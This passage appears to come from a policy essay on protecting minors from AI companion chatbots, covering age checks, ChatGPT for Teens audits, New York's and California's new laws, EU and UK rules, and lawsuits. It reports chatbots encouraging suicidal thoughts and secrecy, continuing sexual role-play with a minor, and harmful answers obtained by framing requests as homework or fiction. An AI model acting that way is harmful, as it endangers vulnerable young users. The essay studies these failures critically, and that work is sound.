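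Nobody seems to have published a comparison of teenagers' wellbeing before and after the change, or a good count of how many stayed. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) calls the company's enforcement of age limits weak because users can easily sign up with a false age. It also reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind down the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. It is unclear how much the loss of its young users contributed to the bankruptcy.

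*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) audited chatbots and found that they could estimate users' ages but did nothing when they identified a child, contrary to the companies' own policies. An audit that measured only the error rate of the age estimates would have missed this.

OpenAI launched its restricted version of ChatGPT on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users get this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the company's system estimates that they are under 18. It is meant to avoid romantic language, limit content on topics such as self-harm and eating disorders, and not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A study mode guides pupils through problems, and parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive warnings in some high-risk situations.

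The best test so far is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, because it has a baseline. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT in July and early August, then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual role-play. But it failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have, and some protections got worse after the launch. Pupils could leave the study mode's tutoring by choosing "Show me the answer", the option the Turkish experiment gives most reason to worry about.

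Separation itself worked badly in this test. Over many days, OpenAI's system never moved accounts registered as adults to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The system might do better with real 13-year-olds, since testers may not behave like them. But if OpenAI defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of a user's age, a claim to be 13 should have triggered that default.

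OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before its parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). If so, the timing would weaken the findings on warnings to parents more than those on ChatGPT's answers. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, so financial interest doesn't obviously explain its harsh verdict of "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

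The Center for Countering Digital Harm (formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate), which counted Grok's images, ran a smaller test in October. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, its researchers set up four accounts for supposed 13-year-olds, linked each to a parent's account, and asked 30 questions from each account about eating disorders, drugs and suicide. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71 questions, often claiming that the question was for homework or fiction, and got a harmful answer to 49 of those too. Only two of the four parents received a warning.

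Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) gives the resulting rates of 41% and 82% in its headline and opening. These rates show how well the safeguards work when someone pushes hard for a harmful answer, not how often an ordinary teenager gets one. The researchers also had no adult accounts for comparison, so the test can't show whether the teen version is safer than the ordinary one.

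OpenAI could find out fairly easily how the restrictions affect teenagers. It released the new features gradually, so it could compare teenagers who got them early with similar ones who got them late. It also moves people out of the teen version when their verified date of birth shows that they have turned 18. A jump in signs of crisis or compulsive use in the weeks after that birthday would be good evidence that the restrictions had been having an effect. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company pointed to its age-specific protections when eight states sued it in October over harm to young users, so it has reason to want such evidence.

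### New York's twelve barred features

New York has chosen to restrict the product for minors by law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bill S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unless a company has established that a user is an adult, its chatbot must not:

1. suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions;
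2. claim or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority;
3. present anything as its own opinion or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks;
4. flatter the user or engage in sycophancy;
5. raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
6. use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago;
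7. deceive minors about being a machine without feelings;
8. simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general bars by regulation;
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults;
11. put keeping the user engaged ahead of its safety guardrails;
12. produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

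New York's bill covers much more than AB 1064, the vetoed Californian bill, which covered only chatbots that simulate a relationship. It applies to any generative AI system, such as ChatGPT, that people can talk to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It exempts customer service, internal business use, and research, efficiency or technical tools that can't respond on other topics. A general chatbot that a pupil uses as a tutor isn't exempt.

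A company that doesn't check its users' ages has to treat all of them as minors. A user counts as a "covered minor" only if the company actually knows that the user is a minor, which by itself would reward companies for not asking. But to offer the barred features, a company must also have used an approved method to determine that the user is not a covered minor.

Until the state's detailed rules on age checks are in force, a company can't rely on a user's claim to be an adult, though it can accept a claim to be a minor. It must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either avoid government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it.

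Several of the bans are vague. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an earlier draft targeted only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but the final text drops that condition. An AI tutor that praises a pupil's essay could be breaking the law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, doubts that companies can tell ordinary responsiveness from illegal behaviour (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

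The twelve-hour limit on memory could make teenagers less safe. A girl who mentioned her asthma on Monday would have to mention it again on Tuesday, and we have seen that medical chatbots do badly when people leave things out. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that OpenAI warned parents only about accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. On a plain reading of the limit, a chatbot in New York couldn't use earlier conversations to detect that a teenager was getting worse, unless a court treated the warning system as separate from the chatbot. The attorney general could address this in the regulations, perhaps by exempting safety warnings.

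### Adults who have to prove their age

Many adults don't want to show a company their face or passport before a private conversation, and a lonely person may give up. The invented app would lose 900 wellbeing-years of benefit for each 1% of adults who left for this reason. If the check stopped 90% of the harm, another 5% of adults would have to leave before open access had the better total. Nobody knows whether a real check would drive away more than that.

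Good design reduces the loss of privacy from age checks. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that an outside firm, Persona, checks the selfie or ID and deletes it within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. New York requires companies to delete the information they collect for an age check immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires them to keep it. Predicting age from behaviour spares most adults from submitting a selfie or ID, but the company has to analyse how everyone uses the product, including the general topics they discuss.

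Character.AI's bankruptcy is a reason not to rely on a company's promises alone. Brinsa reports an opening bid of $10 million for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories, on condition that a court allows the chats to be sold without asking users for consent again. The package described is of chats rather than age-check records, but a collection of ID photos would be just as attractive to a buyer. Deleting the photos would prevent a company from selling them later.

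### Teenagers who lose support or go elsewhere

Some teenagers lose something they value when access is restricted. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) gathers accounts from users of companion chatbots. Some supported stronger protection for minors but regarded sudden, total bans as harmful, especially for people who relied on the chatbots to cope. One user wanted sensible limits and no sexual material instead of complete removal. Another reported that a chatbot continued unwanted sexual role-play after the user disclosed being underage, so leaving access unrestricted can also harm minors.

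These accounts can't show how many teenagers benefit, but that number affects the verdict. In the earlier variation, where 30% of the invented app's minors gain 0.5 points and 5% lose 2, the open app totals +95,000. The age check cuts the total to +86,000 because it shuts out more benefit than harm. If everyone who fails the check instead gets a restricted version that does no harm, keeps half of the minors' gains and gives the adults 0.06 points each, the total recovers to +95,450, and the app harms 4,500 fewer minors than the open version. That is a strong argument for restricted versions over bans, if someone can build one that keeps half of the gains.

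A teenager who loses one chatbot may also find a worse one. Ambrose's objection to blanket bans would be strongest here, but there seem to be no good data on such moves. If a rival app did 3 points of harm to each harmed minor instead of 2, the restriction would leave the vulnerable minors stopped by the check worse off as a group only if more than two thirds of them moved to that app.

A law that covers the whole market makes it harder for users to switch to another chatbot. New York's law applies to any company that offers such a chatbot to users in the state, wherever the company is, although an anonymous foreign app may ignore it. Researchers could use Character.AI's deadline of 25 November 2025 to look for a later jump in young users at its rivals, if those rivals were willing to share their records.

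### Vulnerable adults

An age check does not protect a depressed 30-year-old, who would get the riskier version after proving her age. Similarly, once a company has properly established that a user is an adult, none of the twelve bans in New York's new law applies, including the bans on encouraging self-harm and secrecy. An older New York law still requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts.

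The bans on encouraging self-harm and secrecy would have been better as rules for everyone, because adults lose nothing of value if a chatbot stops encouraging suicide. Age is a more sensible dividing line for features such as warmth, memory and opinions, which many adults enjoy and which may harm only some people. Adults who want protection from those features could choose the restricted version. OpenAI already allows something close to this, since an adult whom its system mistakes for a teenager can usually leave the protections on instead of proving their age.

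## Auditing after release, liability and compensation

An age check or a restricted version may work worse than a company expected, and the company will usually learn this only from people already using the product. Someone outside the company should be able to see the same evidence. If the product has harmed people, someone may have to compensate them.

### What an outside auditor needs

To test a claim group by group, an auditor needs data on how users are doing compared with similar people who don't have the product. The company should split the data by users' age and by vulnerabilities they had before signing up, such as loneliness or an eating disorder. Companies have many conversations on record but little data on outcomes, so they would have to survey a random sample of users and follow up with those who leave.

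Incident reports from people who don't use the product, such as parents, partners, teachers and strangers, can also reveal a harmed group that nobody had listed, as reports from the women in Grok's pictures could have. These reports can't show how common a harm is, but auditors can use them to decide what to investigate.

The company should also hand over its own estimates, dated before the release, of how many people of each age would gain or lose, so that an auditor can check them against what happened. Companies have a reason not to write such estimates down. The economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors punished a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. A law requiring the estimates would at least put every company in the same position.

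Finally, the company needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when it will restrict or withdraw the product. Suppose the maker of the invented companion app makes a random 2,000 of the minors who sign up wait a year, and compares them with 2,000 who get the app at once. Life satisfaction falls by 2 points or more for 10% of those who wait and 15% of those with the app. The estimated difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 7. The company could have adopted either of these rules:

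- Close the app to minors if the whole interval is above 2 points.
- Keep the app open to minors only if the whole interval is below 2 points.

Here both rules close the app to minors. But if 11% of those with the app had declined, the interval would run from about −1 to 3, and only the second rule would close it. The first rule makes minors bear the uncertainty, while the second puts it on the company and any minors who benefit. If the company chose between the rules after seeing the results, it would probably choose the first.

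The rule should also specify how often to test the data. A company that tested its accumulating data every month at the 5% level would get at least one false alarm in a year about a fifth of the time, even if the app affected nobody. Drug trials avoid this by requiring stronger evidence in early tests. The rule should also specify what happens when it is triggered, since adult users would lose 90,000 wellbeing-years if the invented app were withdrawn altogether.

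### What California's new law requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, eleven months after he vetoed AB 1064. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, according to *A Victory for Children* from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Most of it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Eichen and Leong think it will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps (*Adam's Law*, 2026).

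The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, does not require a yearly risk assessment, although GovBuddy's own summary still says so. A company that lets minors use its companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified version. The assessment covers four kinds of harm:

1. bodily injury or loss of money that the company could reasonably have foreseen;
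2. serious mental or emotional damage, if it was also foreseeable, "to a reasonable child";
3. highly offensive intrusions on privacy;
4. illegal discrimination.

SB 1119 doesn't require anyone to assess benefits. A company need not estimate what minors gain from its chatbot, or what they lose under the law's default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. Companies advertise benefits voluntarily, but advertising isn't evidence. A company could therefore comply fully with the law without producing anything that supports or refutes a net-benefit claim.

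Legislators had considered a more detailed assessment. The June version of a parallel bill, AB 2023, required companies to consider differing risks across age groups and developmental stages, known vulnerabilities of children, and data from actual use, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026), a Californian news organisation. AB 2023 stalled on 30 August. SB 1119 had the same list in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), but the final text dropped all three items, so a company can treat a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old as one group.

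Two phrases in the final text could leave out some of the people harmed. If a court takes "a reasonable child" to mean a typical one, companies could ignore harm suffered only by unusually vulnerable children, such as the 5,000 minors in the invented app. The law also counts only harm caused by "the child's use" of a chatbot, whereas the June versions counted harm from anyone's use. The final definition would not cover a girl whose photograph a stranger altered with a chatbot. Companies must still give third parties a way to report risks to children, and the Attorney General must open a complaints channel by 2028.

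A company must have its first outside audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a companion chatbot if that is later, and then one every two years. It also needs an audit before making any modification that its own risk assessment links to a greater risk for children. The auditor reports on whether the company has adopted and followed the required policies, including how it tested its safeguards, so an app that harmed 5% of the minors using it could pass if its maker had followed the procedures.

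Few people will see the full results. The company sends the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days of receiving the report, and posts a high-level summary on its website within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only for cause, and must keep it confidential. The June bills would have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need no audit until 2032, which would very probably have exempted Character.AI.

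Legislators passed two versions of the audit section, and the shorter one should apply because a separate law on auditors, AB 1405, also passed. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a state register of AI auditors, due by 2029, and a ban on auditing a company in which the auditor has a financial interest. Auditors also may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job there for a year afterwards.

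### How Europe and Britain compare

European and British laws handle groups better in some respects, but none of the duties below includes an estimate of benefits.

| Duty | When | Groups considered separately | People who don't use the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1119 | Before a new or substantially modified release | Minors, as one group | Mostly left out |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Throughout the product's life | Under-18s and other vulnerable groups | Included |
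| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Before first use | Every category of people likely to be affected | Included |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly, and before major changes | Minors | Included |
| UK Online Safety Act, children's assessment | Kept up to date, and before significant changes | Children of different ages and characteristics | Mostly left out |

Article 9 of the AI Act comes closest to a rule fixed in advance. Providers of "high-risk" systems must test them against metrics and thresholds they have already defined, and must use data gathered after release to look for further risks. High-risk systems include AI that evaluates pupils' learning and many AI medical devices, but not most companion chatbots. Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies and companies that provide public services, so it could cover a state school that grades pupils with AI, but not a firm that sells a companion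 app. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or later.

The Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits and gives approved researchers access to data, but it applies in full only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X's failure to assess Grok shows that a company can file its yearly reports and still leave out the product causing harm.

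Britain's Online Safety Act requires the split by age that California dropped. However, the Act as passed in 2023 deals with harmful content on services where users share or search for material, so it left out many chatbots that talk to one person in private. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act treat some benefits as rights. Both require companies to consider freedom of expression when they choose safety measures. This gives adults some protection against excessive restrictions, whether or not the chatbot makes them less lonely.

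### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been talking to Character.AI's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

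Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They say ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from letting his family notice. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The case seems not to have reached a verdict yet.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege deception and public nuisance, and want changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages, as Stanciuc reports. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the alleged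 incidents may all predate ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that the newer version may be no safer.

OpenAI's response to the states included a claim of benefit. It told reporters that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Both figures could be true even if ChatGPT harmed some teenagers. A boy who does his homework with ChatGPT may also tell it that he wants to die. And if 5% of teenagers spent three hours a day on it and the rest six minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. OpenAI could publish the share of teenagers who use it for more than two hours a day.

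Two more states sued in November. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that Oregon is seeking at least $2 billion to compensate its residents, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims. Split equally among all Oregonians, $2 billion would be about $470 each, which is far too little for a bereaved family and would also go to people who were never harmed. Civil penalties usually go to the state. Under SB 1119 they go to the prosecutor's office or a state fund, though a harmed child can also sue for damages.

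### The risk-utility test

An injured person who sues over a product's design usually has to show that the design was defective. Many American courts use a risk-utility test. Under the American Law Institute's version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. In California's version, the plaintiff first shows that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what consumers would have lost.

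The test adds up benefits across different people, so a jury can weigh the convenience of every user against the injuries of a few, which is collectivist risk-weighing. But it compares the product with a safer design rather than with no product. The invented app's total of +80,000 wellbeing-years would therefore be no defence if a cheap and perfect age check had been available.

If the check is imperfect, the outcome of a case could depend on small differences in its error rate. Suppose the check would let in half of the vulnerable minors and wrongly restrict 5% of the adults. Adding it would have prevented a loss of 5,000 wellbeing-years among minors and caused a loss of 4,500 among adults, so the open app is defective. If the check restricted 6% of the adults, they would lose 5,400, and the open app would not be defective. A girl whom the check would have kept out has lost 2 points in both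 situations, but she wins compensation only in the first.

Juries don't calculate like this, and a juror who has listened to a grieving mother for a week may well give the adults' comfort little weight. That could correct a flaw in the test or distort it, depending on one's view of adding up gains and losses. The American Law Institute also excludes some benefits, so a company can't defend a design by arguing that liability would reduce its profits or eliminate jobs in its industry.

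### What compensation can repair

Compensation in a lawsuit, unlike the hypothetical payments in the Kaldor–Hicks test, requires proof of who was harmed. In the app trial discussed earlier, 10% of minors declined without the app and 15% with it. Among 100,000 minors with the app, 15,000 would decline, and 10,000 of them would have declined anyway. The chance that the app caused any one minor's decline is therefore about one in three. A civil court normally asks whether the product more likely than not caused the injury, so on these statistics alone none of the 15,000 would win compensation.

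A court could instead award each claimant a third of £26,000, or about £8,700. The company would then pay £130 million, the correct total for the harm it caused, but the 5,000 minors it harmed would get only a third of what they lost, and the rest would go to claimants whose injuries it did not cause. Conversation records can help courts make more accurate awards in individual cases. SB 1119 requires companies to keep these records for at least three years if they show serious self-harm, or a risk of it, by a child.

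Money can repair some losses fairly well, such as the cost of therapy or a term of missed work, but when someone dies, the person who lost the most can't receive anything. Payment may still help the parents, and a trial may establish what happened. Several American states traditionally limited damages for a death to the family's financial loss, which is small when a schoolchild dies.

Lost schooling falls in between. The pupils in the Turkish experiment lost about 0.2 standard deviations on their exam, and the Nigerian pupils gained slightly more than that from six weeks of guided lessons. The tests were different, but the comparison suggests that extra teaching could make up a loss of this size, though it would come too late for a pupil who had already missed a university place. The Turkish pupils also didn't realise they had learned less, so they wouldn't have known to sue. SB 1119 wouldn't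 help them much, since its four kinds of harm don't obviously include learning less maths.

A company must also be able to pay compensation. Character.AI's bankruptcy probably means that any family with an unsettled claim will have to seek payment alongside its other creditors. The adults who enjoyed the app will already have had their benefit, and no one can recover it to compensate those families. Regulators could require companies to hold insurance or a reserve before they offer AI companions to minors.

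### Whether liability drives out useful products

The main objection to liability is that a company would pay for the harm it causes but receive only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose the invented app's maker earns a profit of £100 a year from each adult, or £90 million in total. If it had to pay £130 million in compensation for the harmed minors, it would close the app, and its adult users would lose gains worth £1.17 billion at HM Treasury's rate.

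The industry made a milder version of this argument about SB 1119. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it without amendments, and the American Innovators Network argued that it would burden start-ups disproportionately. The revenue exemption partly addresses the start-up complaint, though a small company's chatbot can harm a teenager as badly as a large one's.

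Under the invented figures, the company could cover the payments by charging each adult an extra £144, and each adult would still be far better off, though some lonely people couldn't afford the increase. The company could also keep minors out, which would protect the adults' gains and remove the cause of the claims. Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to under-18s while it was facing lawsuits, before SB 1119 existed. It later blamed legal pressures, among others, for its bankruptcy, so both sides can cite it as an example.

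Liability can also be too weak. If nine in ten of the harmed minors never sued, the company would pay £13 million for £130 million of harm and would have little reason to change. This seems the more likely mistake for a companion chatbot, because unhappiness is hard to trace to an app and many young users keep their conversations private. Weak liability is less likely in cases of suicide, where families do sue.

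Liability can also be too heavy. Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s and raised fears of shortages. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation programme, funded by a tax that is now 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Families of injured children can claim without proving that the vaccine was defective. The programme comes unusually close to making the people who benefit from vaccines compensate the few who are harmed.

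A levy on companion apps could work in the same way, and £144 per adult would fund the scheme for the invented app. But the vaccine programme relies on an official list of injuries and how soon after a dose each must appear. Nobody could write such a list for chatbots yet, because the outcome data an auditor would need don't exist.
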